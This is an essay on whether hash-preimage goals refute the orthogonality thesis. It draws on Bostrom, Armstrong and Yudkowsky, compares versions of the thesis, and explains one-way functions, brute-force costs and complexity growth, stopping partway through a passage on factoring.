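# One-way functions and the orthogonality thesis: goals that may be out of reach for every mind

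## Background: intelligence, final goals and functions that are hard to reverse

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants are separate matters. In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, it serves mainly as a warning that a very capable machine need not have decent aims. One-way functions, which come from cryptography, are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impossible to reverse with a practical amount of computation. They bear on the thesis because an agent could have the goal of reversing such a function, and that goal may be one that no agent can achieve.

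### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its usual wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, and a position along one doesn't determine the position along the other. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal".

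The standard illustration of the orthogonality thesis, the paperclip maximiser, is older than the thesis's wording. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers might produce it through a mistake in designing its goals, and it would then turn first the earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine need not be stupid or confused. It may know that people find the project pointless, but that knowledge does not change its goal, and making paperclips well takes the same kind of prediction and planning as doing anything else well.

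The thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, not about which agents people will build or which are likely to arise. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the logical possibility of a combination doesn't make it practically easy to give a superintelligence some chosen goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky reads the basic claim the same way, as saying that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent with the goal in question. He also defends a strong form, on which pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond the computational tractability of the goal itself. On the basic claim, the paperclip maximiser counts in the thesis's favour even if no laboratory ever comes near building one. A thousand benevolent superintelligences would not refute the thesis, because a critic has to find a goal that no highly intelligent agent could have.

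Some goals of that sort do exist, which is why the wording contains "more or less". A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these as weak constraints that don't undermine the main idea. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally. To fix this, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals so long or complicated that merely holding them would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. Neither exclusion covers a goal that fits in one sentence and has nothing to do with the agent's intelligence, but is extraordinarily difficult to achieve.

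### Final goals, objectives and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Armstrong describes final goals as an agent's "ultimate objectives". The paperclip maximiser wants wire and electricity only as means to make paperclips, and would drop either one if it could make paperclips from something else. Here, an objective is a goal written as a rule that scores outcomes. The paperclip maximiser's score is the number of paperclips. Other objectives are pass-or-fail, giving one point if a certain thing happens and zero if it doesn't. Such a rule is easy to write down, but there may be no action available to the agent that scores well under it.

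"Intelligence" here has Bostrom's deliberately narrow meaning: "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". It doesn't include wisdom or good character. If it did, the paperclip maximiser would be unintelligent by definition, and the thesis would be a dispute about the meaning of a word. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed dozens of definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) and settled on a similar one, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Because the range is wide, an agent can fail completely at one particular goal and still count as highly intelligent if it does well at many others.

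Researchers disagree about whether the definition of intelligence should include limits on time and computing power. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the fuller treatment of Legg and Hutter's definition, describes adding resource limits as "either superfluous, or wrong". Armstrong includes them, saying that a better term for what he means would be the ability to solve problems effectively given limited knowledge and resources. The choice matters little for a goal like making paperclips, but it matters a good deal for one-way functions, because an agent with endless time could reverse any of them by trying every possible input until one worked. Only an agent with limited resources can face a goal that has a solution but is still out of its reach. Every physical agent has limited resources, so Armstrong's reading is more useful here.

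### Hash functions, ciphers and brute force

The computer scientist Leonid Levin (2003) remarks in *The Tale of One-Way Functions* that "many things are easier to do than to reverse". For example, multiplying two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² steps by the method taught in school, but nobody knows an algorithm for ordinary computers that finds the prime factors of a large product in anywhere near as few.

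Hash functions are the clearest example for this report. A hash function takes a string of bits (zeros and ones) of any length and returns a string of fixed length, so a one-word message and a feature film produce outputs of the same size. The *hash function* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares the output to a fingerprint of the file. An input that produces a given output is called a preimage of that output. One property that cryptographers expect of a good hash function, according to Quynh Dang's *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (2012), is that finding any preimage of a randomly chosen output should be computationally infeasible. Nobody has proved that the hash functions in use have this property.

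A real hash function such as SHA-256 returns 256 bits, which is too many to picture. A toy version that keeps only the leftmost 16 bits has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible outputs, which we can read as the whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. The toy hash of "hello" is 11,506. Capitalizing the H changes it to 6,239, which has no visible relation to the first number. This is how a hash function is supposed to behave when its input changes slightly.

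Suppose an agent's goal is to find some text whose toy hash is exactly 12,345. It can check a guess in one step by computing the hash. Finding a correct guess is harder, because failed guesses don't help the agent choose what to try next. A text that hashes to 12,344 is no nearer to success than one that hashes to 60,000. So the agent tries one text after another until one passes. This is brute force, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines as listing all the possible solutions and testing them in turn.

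Each new text has about one chance in 65,536 of being right. The agent has an even chance of success after about 45,000 tries and needs 65,536 on average. This agrees with Dang's rule that the expected work of finding a preimage for a hash shortened to n bits is 2^n.

At a million tries a second, a computer gets through tens of thousands of tries in less than a tenth of a second, so a 16-bit hash is too weak to protect anything. But the toy example does show that finding an answer takes far more work than checking one. Each extra bit doubles the average search, so a 17-bit hash takes 131,072 tries, while checking a guess still takes one step.

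A cipher, unlike a hash function, is meant to be reversible, but only by people who have its key, a secret string of bits. The cipher uses the key to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into gibberish (the ciphertext) and back again. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, by Dworkin, Barker and colleagues, specifies a cipher for the US government that works on blocks of 128 bits and takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. An outsider who has both a message and its encrypted form can search for the key by brute force, trying one key after another until one turns the first text into the second. A toy cipher with a 16-bit key has only 65,536 keys to try, and on average the search ends about halfway through. The difficulty of the goal depends on what the agent knows, since someone who already has the key doesn't need to search. An ordinary hash function has no such key, and even its designers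 have no private way to reverse it.

Brute force requires no insight, so even a very unintelligent agent can use it, provided it can run the test and keep going. A more intelligent agent has an advantage with a goal like this only if it can find a regularity in the function that lets it skip most of the tries, or if it can get more computing power. How much extra computing power helps depends on how fast the number of tries grows.

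### Polynomial and exponential growth

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, usually written n. For a hash function, n can be the number of bits in the output, and for multiplication, the number of digits. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. It is exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, where adding one to n doubles the number of steps. Finding an input that produces a given n-bit hash by brute force takes about 2ⁿ tries.

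The figures below come from the University of Victoria's *Understanding Time Complexity*, a course page that reproduces a comparison by Michael Garey and David Johnson. They are for a computer that performs a million steps a second.

| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.0001 seconds | 0.0004 seconds | 0.0016 seconds | 0.0036 seconds |
| n⁵ | 0.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 13 minutes |
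| 2ⁿ | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 12.7 days | 366 centuries |

The exponential method is faster than the n⁵ one at small sizes, but it is much slower by n = 40, and at n = 60 it would take many human lifetimes.

Faster hardware helps little when the number of steps a program takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a program takes 2ⁿ steps and a computer can handle a problem of size 1,000 in an hour, a computer ten times as fast can handle only size 1,003 in the same hour, according to *Growth rates*, a chapter of a university course text on data structures. If the program took n² steps, the faster computer could handle a size of about 3,160. The same arithmetic applies to minds, so an agent that thinks a thousand times as fast as its rival, but has no better method, can search only about ten more bits in the same time.

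The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that gaps this large amount to differences in kind. He compares writing down a thousand-digit number, which takes a few minutes, with counting up to it. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, and they generally treat a problem as intractable if every algorithm for it takes exponential time. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps therefore counts as efficient even though it is useless in practice, and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient even though it would be far quicker on any input of ordinary size. Aaronson defends the convention because polynomial algorithms have been fast in practice often enough for theorists to rely on it. For a single hash function of fixed length, however, the actual number of steps matters more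 than whether the running time is classed as polynomial or exponential.

Suppose someone gives an agent the full 256-bit version of the toy goal, which is to find a text with a particular hash. The goal still fits in a sentence, and checking a guess is still quick, but the number of tries needed has doubled 240 times. If the function has no shortcut, greater intelligence won't reduce that number. An agent of any level of intelligence could apparently have this goal, and none would achieve it. If no mind can achieve some goals, is it false that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, or are those goals just hard?

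## The argument from hard goals, and what strong orthogonality claims

The case for calling the thesis false is short:

1. Some goals are too hard for any agent to achieve efficiently.
2. According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, every goal has some possible agent that pursues it as well as other agents pursue theirs.
3. So the strong form is false.

Suppose an agent's goal is to find a text with a particular 256-bit hash. If premise 1 is right, even the best possible agent with this goal will fail, while a competent paperclip maximiser will make millions of paperclips. But premise 2 requires that some agent could be as good at finding the text as the maximiser is at making paperclips.

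Later sections test premise 1, along with the words "any agent" and "pursue". Premise 2 is wrong. It is a claim about what the strong form means, so checking it mostly means reading the wording closely.

### The weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky opens by claiming that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal", and distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a tractable goal, "somewhere in the design space" (the set of all possible agents) "is an agent that optimizes that goal". The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient or have any weird defects of reflectivity". A defect of reflectivity would be something like a blind spot that keeps the agent from noticing how pointless its goal is.

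The strong form is that there is "no extra difficulty or complication in the existence of an intelligent agent" with a given goal, "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal". A goal is tractable to the extent that an agent can work out how to pursue it with a feasible amount of computation. The last quoted phrase, the tractability clause, therefore sets aside any difficulty in finding policies that lead to high U-scores, where U is the rule that scores outcomes. Any other obstacle to the agent still counts against the strong form.

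Premise 2 omits the clause. Yudkowsky can hardly have overlooked goals like the preimage one, because his own example of an intractable goal involves a hash function. He imagines an agent that wants the SHA512 hash of the universe's digitized quantum state to be 0 as often as possible. (SHA512 is similar to SHA-256 but returns 512 bits.) He calls this goal exceptionally intractable and says we couldn't figure out how to achieve it even if aliens paid us.

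The example mixes two difficulties, inverting the hash and controlling the universe. The agent would have to find a state of the universe that hashes to 0, then arrange every particle into that state, including the particles that make up its own computers.

Either difficulty alone would defeat the agent. Even if it could arrange the universe however it liked, it would still need to find a description of a state with the right hash, and only about one description in 2⁵¹², a number 155 digits long, has it. If somebody gave the agent such a description, it would then have to rearrange all the matter there is, quite possibly into a state that physics doesn't allow. The agent might as well do nothing, since the hash changes whenever the universe does, and each new state has the same tiny chance of having the right one.

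The difficulty of controlling the universe is unrelated to one-way functions, since an agent that wanted to stack all the stars into a cube would face it too. The goal of writing down a text with a given 256-bit hash is a cleaner test, because the agent needs to control nothing bigger than a screen, and any remaining difficulty comes from the hash function.

Yudkowsky pairs the SHA512 goal with a contradictory one, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A preimage goal isn't contradictory. There are far more possible texts than 256-bit hashes, so a typical hash has an enormous number of preimages, and an agent that stumbled on one would know at once. The tractability clause covers the apple goal because nothing could satisfy it, and the preimage goal because there is no known way to find a preimage in time.

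### The aliens who pay

To test whether a difficulty comes from the goal or from the agent that has it, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We don't care about paperclips, but we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips different policies would produce and look for one that produces many. We would also grow food, because we couldn't make many paperclips if we were starving.

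On the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as the people working for the money. This would be false if wanting paperclips required some kind of stupidity. For example, an agent might keep wanting them only if it never understood how pointless they were, and that failure of understanding might spread to the rest of its thinking. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would then make more, because it would not have this handicap.

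The test therefore keeps the outcome the same and changes the reason for seeking it. W(U) is the best score on U that an agent could reach with a fixed stock of resources if it wanted U for its own sake. P(U) is the best score the agent could reach with the same resources if someone paid it enough to pursue U. The strong form is that, for every goal U, W(U) is at least as high as P(U), or very nearly. Premise 2 compares W(U) with W(V), where U and V are different goals, such as finding preimages and making paperclips. The strong form implies nothing about how those two compare.

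(The resources do need to be the same. Someone who has just earned a million dollars for the first paperclip can buy a factory, and an unpaid paperclip lover can't. It is fairer to imagine that the aliens pay only when the work is over.)

The test can be applied to finding a preimage. Two equally capable agents get identical computers and enough time for a million tries. One wants the text, and the other wants the aliens' money. Both have the same chance of success at every hash length, and that chance falls sharply as the hash gets longer. With 16 bits, both are almost certain to succeed. With 20 bits, each has a 61% chance. With 30 bits, the chance is about one in a thousand, and with 256 bits, it is about one in 10⁷¹.

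It also doesn't matter if the function has a hidden weakness. Whether a text has a certain hash is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking or why. Yudkowsky makes the same point about paperclips with David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Which policy leads to the most paperclips is purely an "is" question, so an agent can answer it well without having any view about what it ought to do. The agent working for money and the agent that wants the text would both study the hash function's design and try to get faster computers, since these are sensible ways to look for a preimage. If they differ at all, the paid agent is more likely to give up, since the expected payment may not cover the electricity.

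For a 256-bit preimage, then, W(U) and P(U) are both practically zero. Premise 1 guarantees this, because a goal that is too hard for any agent is too hard both for agents paid to achieve it and for agents that want it for its own sake. This assumes that the goal is equally hard for both kinds of agent, which needs a separate argument. To refute the strong form, a critic needs a goal that agents can achieve for money but not out of desire, so a goal that no agent can achieve is not a counterexample.

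### Which versions hard goals refute

The strong form is one of several versions of the thesis, and premise 2 might fit another one better. Bostrom's version has no tractability clause, and his caveat about minds too simple to hold their goals doesn't exclude preimage goals, because they are very short to state.

Under Bostrom's broad definition of intelligence, an agent can be highly intelligent even if it fails to find a preimage of a 256-bit hash, as long as it designs new computer chips and advances the mathematics of hashing in the attempt. If intelligence instead meant success at the agent's own final goal, every agent with this goal would score zero, and the goal would count against his orthogonality thesis.

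Armstrong's restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", apart from the two kinds he excludes. His requirement that goals be "of feasible complexity" limits how hard a goal can be to hold, not how hard it can be to achieve. The restricted thesis therefore covers the goal of finding a preimage.

In a footnote, Armstrong allows that an agent could have even a logically impossible goal. His example is constructing a disproof of modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B") within classical logic, which he calls "a perfectly fine goal for an intelligence to have". The agent would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. If an agent can have an impossible goal, it can surely have one that is possible but takes too much computation to achieve.

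Elsewhere in the same paper, Armstrong is less careful. He says that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is a goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. It supposedly follows that a highly motivated human society with huge resources could not achieve G, and that no alien society could either. Armstrong finds all of this extraordinary, and he thinks the part about human society goes against everything we know about human nature. In an earlier draft, he says we can assume the thesis holds in theory until someone produces such a G, with strong arguments that it meets the conditions.

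A preimage goal meets the conditions about human and alien societies. If the hash function is as hard as cryptographers believe, no amount of motivation will help, and this has nothing to do with human nature. But it doesn't follow that no intelligent agent could have the goal. Armstrong derives the claims about societies from the claim about algorithms, and the reverse inference is invalid. I think he was wrong to list failure to achieve G among the reasons why no intelligent agent could want it.

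Armstrong's own version of the payment test avoids the mistake. He imagines a truthful and powerful being who demands that a society design an algorithm with goal G, promising great rewards for success and threatening destruction for failure. A society that knew how to build capable agents could probably meet that demand if G were a preimage goal, but it could not meet a demand for the preimage itself.

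The table compares these versions with an unrestricted one, which is what premise 2 describes.

| Version | Claim | What it leaves out | Do hard goals refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal | A few odd cases, such as goals too complicated for a simple mind | No, provided an agent can have a goal that it can't achieve |
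| Armstrong, restricted thesis | Highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal | Goals too complex to hold, and goals about the agent's own intelligence | No, with the same proviso |
| Yudkowsky, weak form | If a goal is tractable, some possible agent optimises for it | Intractable goals | No, because it doesn't cover them |
| Yudkowsky, strong form | Wanting an outcome for its own sake adds no difficulty to achieving it | The difficulty of the goal itself | No |
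| Unrestricted version | Every goal has an agent that achieves it as well as other agents achieve theirs | Nothing | Yes, if such goals exist |

It is hard to find a defender of the unrestricted version. Bostrom adds caveats, Armstrong calls the literal thesis false, and Yudkowsky includes the tractability clause. Something close to the unrestricted version does appear in critics' writing. Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, sets out to refute the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent, and calls it the strong orthogonality thesis in an earlier version of the abstract. This differs from Yudkowsky's strong form, which includes the tractability clause.

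A forum post, *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, starts from nearly the same definition. The wording comes from Armstrong, who uses it to summarise Bostrom's idea before defending a narrower claim. A commenter objected that the thesis makes only the much weaker claim that intelligence and goals can in principle be independent.

This mistake is easy to make because Yudkowsky writes "any kind of goal" in the first sentence of his introduction and adds the qualification about computational tractability in the second. A reader who misses or forgets the qualification is left with a claim that a hash function seems to refute.

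### Does the clause make the thesis empty?

One objection is that if the clause excuses every failure at a hard goal, it might excuse every failure. The thesis would then reduce to the claim that an agent can achieve any goal except the ones it can't achieve, which is true but trivial.

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, raises a general version of this worry. He suspects that people who defend orthogonality start with a "true-but-useless" reading of it, then switch, perhaps without noticing, to a "useful-but-implausible" one when they want to draw conclusions from it. His example is an agent with circular preferences, one that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. The defenders he has talked to agree that such an agent could not be arbitrarily powerful, but they say that circular preferences lie outside the space of goals the thesis covers.

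Geraschenko then asks which goals that space contains. If it contains every goal that our current understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, he thinks the thesis is probably false, since a better understanding is likely to rule out more goals. If it contains whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology.

If calling a goal "tractable" just means that an agent that wants it can achieve it, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is true by definition, and no discovery about minds could refute it.

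Yudkowsky answers that the clause covers only the "object-level search problem", which is working out which external actions will achieve an external goal. It doesn't cover how the agent can make sure it keeps wanting U, or what sort of successor would still want U. If those problems turn out to be especially hard for some goals, that would count against the strong form. Yudkowsky says he wants the claim to be true as a matter of fact, not because of a clever definition of the optimisation problem.

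For a preimage-seeker, the object-level search includes hashing texts, looking for weaknesses in the function and buying computers, but not staying interested in preimages. Suppose every mind good enough to do serious cryptanalysis lost its desire for preimages along the way and came to care about elegant mathematics instead. Agents paid to find preimages would keep going, since they never cared about preimages themselves, and they would do better than the preimage-seekers. This would refute the strong form, and the difficulty of finding preimages would be no defence.

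So the strong form does rule something out. Another sign that it has content is that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts it. In the comments under his page, Yudkowsky suggests counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, on which the shortfall vanishes as agents become more sophisticated. But he thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the maximiser had to be only 50% as efficient.

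In one of Christiano's examples of how orthogonality might fail, a powerful agent contains many internal processes and might need constant effort to stop some of them from spreading at the expense of its goal. An agent that only wanted to expand its own influence could worry less about this, which would give it an advantage. Suppose a preimage-seeker had to use a tenth of its computing power to control these processes, and a rival that found preimages in exchange for influence did not. With a 20-bit hash and enough computing power for a million tries each, the seeker's chance of success would be about 58% and the rival's 61%. With a 256-bit hash, the difference would be too small for anyone ever to measure. Hard goals are therefore a poor test of strong orthogonality, because every agent's chance of success is close to zero.

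Christiano also expects trouble from different goals, and thinks human values are a much more likely case of failure than paperclips. Yudkowsky attributes to him the possibility that only some tractable goals would stay stable in powerful agents, perhaps because training inside the agent can properly supervise only goals defined directly on its sense data. A preimage goal would do rather well by that standard, because an agent can check any attempt with one quick calculation, which it can't do for an attempt to make people's lives go well.

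That answers Geraschenko's charge that the thesis is a tautology, but not the charge that it is useless. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to support two propositions: that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that someone who tries and gets it wrong won't end up with a nice AI anyway. Neither depends on hash functions. When Geraschenko brings up circular preferences, Yudkowsky replies that all the arguments he knows of that rely on orthogonality still work if we leave such agents out. The same is true of agents that seek preimages. If we removed every intractable goal from the thesis, a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser would both still be possible, and those are the agents people argue about.

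I find Geraschenko more convincing on the evidence for the thesis. One argument for it is that there are so many possible minds that almost any goal must belong to one of them. Geraschenko compares this to saying that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. No integer does, even though there are infinitely many, and there could likewise be theorems that restrict what powerful minds can want. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument from size doesn't settle the matter and relies on later arguments about whether an agent's goals would remain stable.

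Under Yudkowsky's page, Geraschenko adds that the argument from tractability seems to be about how hard various goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. The difficulty of finding preimages is no evidence that an agent couldn't have that goal. Similarly, the ease of making paperclips doesn't by itself show that a superintelligence could care about nothing else. The payment test relies on the assumption that we can replace the desire for money with a desire for paperclips without changing the rest of the mind, and that assumption needs separate support.

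*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that some people who warn about AI slide from claiming that an unfriendly AI is possible to claiming that one is likely. That may well be a fair criticism of some of them, but hard goals don't support it, because the existence of preimage-seekers in the space of possible minds has no bearing on how probable an unfriendly AI is.

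### Other objections that turn on tractability

The tractability clause is also a problem for several other attempts to refute the thesis. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, another forum post, argues that an agent's goals depend on what its model of the world can represent. A worm with 302 neurons can't want a job, because it has no concept of a job. Even a superintelligence is smaller than the world it lives in, so some concepts will be too large for it. The post concludes that this kills the thesis "stone-dead". A commenter replied that conceptual complexity can fairly be counted as part of tractability, and that the post was attacking a more naive version of the thesis.

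I think the commenter is roughly right, though the payment test gives a better reason. A worm can neither work for a wage nor want a job, so wanting the goal is no harder for it than pursuing the goal for pay. The objection is stronger against Bostrom's version, where "any level of intelligence" includes very low levels, but he already allows for minds too simple to hold a complicated goal. The worm fails because the goal is too big for it to represent, whereas the goal of finding a hash preimage is easy to represent but nearly impossible to achieve.

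*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that an agent trying to optimise the world is part of that world, so its model of the world must include itself. The agent also has to care about keeping that model accurate, or it will wreck the model and stop functioning. On this view, a powerful agent can't have just any goal, because its goal has to include not breaking its world model. The author concedes in the comments that the tractability clause might already cover this, because self-reference makes the problem computationally intractable.

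The concession isn't quite the right answer. By Yudkowsky's rule, the clause would not cover a difficulty that arose only for agents that wanted the outcome for its own sake, but this difficulty also arises for agents working for pay. They are just as much a part of the world and need an accurate model just as badly. In the SHA512 example, the universe's quantum state includes the agent's own computers, so every step of the calculation changes the state whose hash the agent is trying to control. The aliens' employees would have the same problem. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can value a good model as a means to its goal, so the final goal doesn't need to mention it.

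Bennett argues that intelligence and goals are not independent. He starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that is supposed to do well in almost any environment. How well it does depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. By changing the machine, we can make AIXI behave as well or as badly as we like. Bennett regards the machine as a kind of body, and argues that every agent has a body that is biased towards some goals and against others.

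This does count against the unrestricted version, and it contains a useful correction, that a goal is tractable or intractable only relative to a particular machine. A chip built for hashing can try far more texts per second than a general-purpose processor of the same size, but is useless for almost everything else. But the two agents in the payment test have the same body, so a body that is bad at finding preimages handicaps both of them. The strong form also requires only that some suitable agent exist for each goal, and the designer can choose a body that suits the goal. Bennett himself says that any policy can be optimal in the right body, which a defender of the strong form could accept. Whether some body could make a preimage easy to find is a harder question that belongs to premise 1.

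A similar reply applies to *Orthogonality is expensive*, which argues that a system able to serve every possible goal equally well would need far too many resources. Specialised systems can exploit patterns that general ones can't, so designers will settle for something between the two. This seems plausible as a prediction about real AI systems, but it doesn't count against the strong form, because Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every design is compatible with every goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power, which can only care about its own sensory data and would be hard to convert into an agent that wanted to fill the world with diamonds. An agent that wants preimages could specialise in hashing, and so could one paid to find them.

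The clause is least relevant to an objection called the obliqueness thesis. Its supporters say that an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve as it gets smarter, and values, which stay fixed. As the agent learns more, the concepts it used to define its goals change, and the goals change with them. For example, a paperclip is a natural category for a creature of roughly human intelligence, but it may look like an arbitrary lump of matter to a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. There is no agreed way to translate the old goal into the new concepts.

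If keeping a goal intact through such changes is difficult, the difficulty is in how to go on pursuing U, and Yudkowsky's rule excludes problems of that kind from the clause. It would count against the strong form if it affected agents that wanted paperclips more than agents that made them for money. It isn't obvious that it would, because a hired superintelligence also has to decide what the aliens will accept as a paperclip. The objection is still plausible for paperclips, and more so for human welfare, but it hardly applies to a preimage goal. A hash function is a fixed recipe for manipulating zeros and ones, so whether a text has the required hash doesn't depend on what the agent comes to believe about physics.

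## What cryptographic hardness guarantees, and what brute force would cost

Premise 1 of the argument from hard goals is that some goals are too hard for any agent to achieve efficiently. One-way functions are the obvious source of such goals, but a function can be one-way in the cryptographic sense and still be possible to invert. For a single fixed function like SHA-256, the theory gives almost no guarantee that inversion is hard. The argument that a SHA-256 preimage is infeasible to find relies on calculating how much computation brute force would take and assuming that no better method exists.

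### The formal definition

Let f be a function that takes strings of bits to strings of bits. It is one-way if it meets two conditions:

1. Some algorithm computes f(x) from x in polynomial time.
2. Take any probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm A, any polynomial p, and a random x of n bits. For all sufficiently large n, the chance that A inverts f(x) is below 1/p(n).

In symbols, the second condition is

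Pr[ f(A(1ⁿ, f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/p(n).

"Probabilistic" means that A can toss coins, and the probability is over both those tosses and the choice of x. A succeeds if it finds any preimage of f(x), not necessarily x. The extra input 1ⁿ, a row of n ones, gives A enough time to write out an answer. Without it, the function that maps each string to its length would count as one-way, only because an algorithm running in time polynomial in the length of that short output couldn't finish writing a preimage. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use an equivalent definition, which requires that no such algorithm reach a success rate of 1/p(n) at infinitely many input lengths.

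A chance is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ isn't. The definition uses this threshold because an attacker who could invert one output in n³ could expect a success after trying about n³ of them, which is still a polynomial amount of work.

This looks like a lot to ask of a function, but a much weaker property is enough. In a weak one-way function, every efficient algorithm fails on at least some modest share of inputs, say 1%. Liu and Pass use a theorem of Andrew Yao's, by which anyone who has a weak one-way function can build a full one. The standard construction applies the weak function to many random inputs at once, and the attacker has to invert every output. If an attacker succeeds with 99% of single outputs, the chance of getting a thousand independent ones all right is about 1 in 23,000. (The proof is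 harder than this, because an attacker needn't treat the outputs separately.)

How hard a problem is also depends on what counts as a step. Levin recalls that Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, found a way to factor numbers in a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. RSA is secure only if factoring is infeasible, but Shamir's method doesn't break it in practice, because the method counts each operation as one step however long the numbers are. Repeated squaring soon produces astronomically long numbers, and a single operation on one of them can test exponentially many candidate factors. No physical machine can multiply such numbers in one step, so cryptographers rejected this way of counting and kept RSA.

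### Random instances

A one-way function can have many outputs that are easy to invert. Anyone with a table of the hashes of common words can recover "hello" from its hash. The definition requires only that efficient algorithms fail on nearly all outputs that come from random inputs.

This is more useful for making hard goals than a worst-case guarantee would be. Levin imagines a problem with easy instances that take n² steps to solve and hard instances that take exponential time both to solve and to find. The universe would be too small to produce a hard instance, so the problem would cause no practical difficulty. A critic of the orthogonality thesis couldn't use it either, because nobody could write down the goal that is supposed to defeat every agent.

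A one-way function f makes it easy to write down a hard goal. One can choose a random x of length n, compute f(x), destroy x, and give an agent the goal of finding a preimage of f(x). The goal has a solution, but if n is large enough, an efficient algorithm will almost certainly fail to find one. Liu and Pass credit Russell Impagliazzo with the observation that one-way functions exist exactly when there is an efficient way to generate hard problems together with their solutions.

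In the definition, A is fixed before x is drawn. This order matters because, for any particular output y that has a preimage, a very fast algorithm can invert y by printing a stored copy of the preimage. The space of all possible agents therefore contains one that achieves the goal immediately, although nobody knows how to pick it out. So "no agent can find a preimage of y" is literally false whenever y has a preimage, and Premise 1 has to be about agents that don't start out with the answer.

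### Growing lengths and fixed functions

A function is one-way if inverting it becomes infeasible as its inputs get longer. SHA-256's output is always 256 bits, so it isn't one-way by the formal definition. Brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries however long the original text was, and because that number is constant, brute force counts as a polynomial-time algorithm.

A function can also be one-way and still be easy to invert on short inputs. Suppose the fastest way to invert a function on n-bit inputs takes 2^√n steps. That grows faster than any polynomial, so the function can be one-way, but at n = 256 the attack takes 65,536 steps, no more than for the toy 16-bit hash. For the attack to take 2²⁵⁶ steps, the inputs would need to be 65,536 bits long.

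Cryptographers therefore use numbers when they make claims about a particular function. They claim that no algorithm running for at most t steps finds a preimage with probability above ε. For SHA-256, they usually assume that an agent that makes q evaluations has a chance of about q/2²⁵⁶ of finding a preimage.

Goals that sound almost alike can also require very different amounts of computation. Black, in *The Ideal-Cipher Model, Revisited*, measures an attacker's chance of finding a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output, in q evaluations. For a random function with n-bit outputs, this chance is of the order of q²/2ⁿ, because each new output could match any of the earlier ones. An agent that wants any two texts with the same SHA-256 hash therefore needs about 2¹²⁸ tries, while an agent that wants a text with one given hash needs about 2²⁵⁶.

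### Faster than brute force, but still not efficient

The definition rules out efficient inversion, but it leaves room for methods that are far better than brute force. Factoring is the best-known case. The crudest way to factor a 2,048-bit product of two 1,024-bit primes is trial division, which means dividing by one candidate after another, up to about 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. The number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, instead collects many numbers that split into small primes and combines them into an equation that reveals the factors. To factor a number N, it takes roughly

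exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. For a 2,048-bit number that comes to about 2¹¹⁷, if we ignore a correction term that shrinks as N grows. Insight has removed some 900 of the 1,024 doublings.

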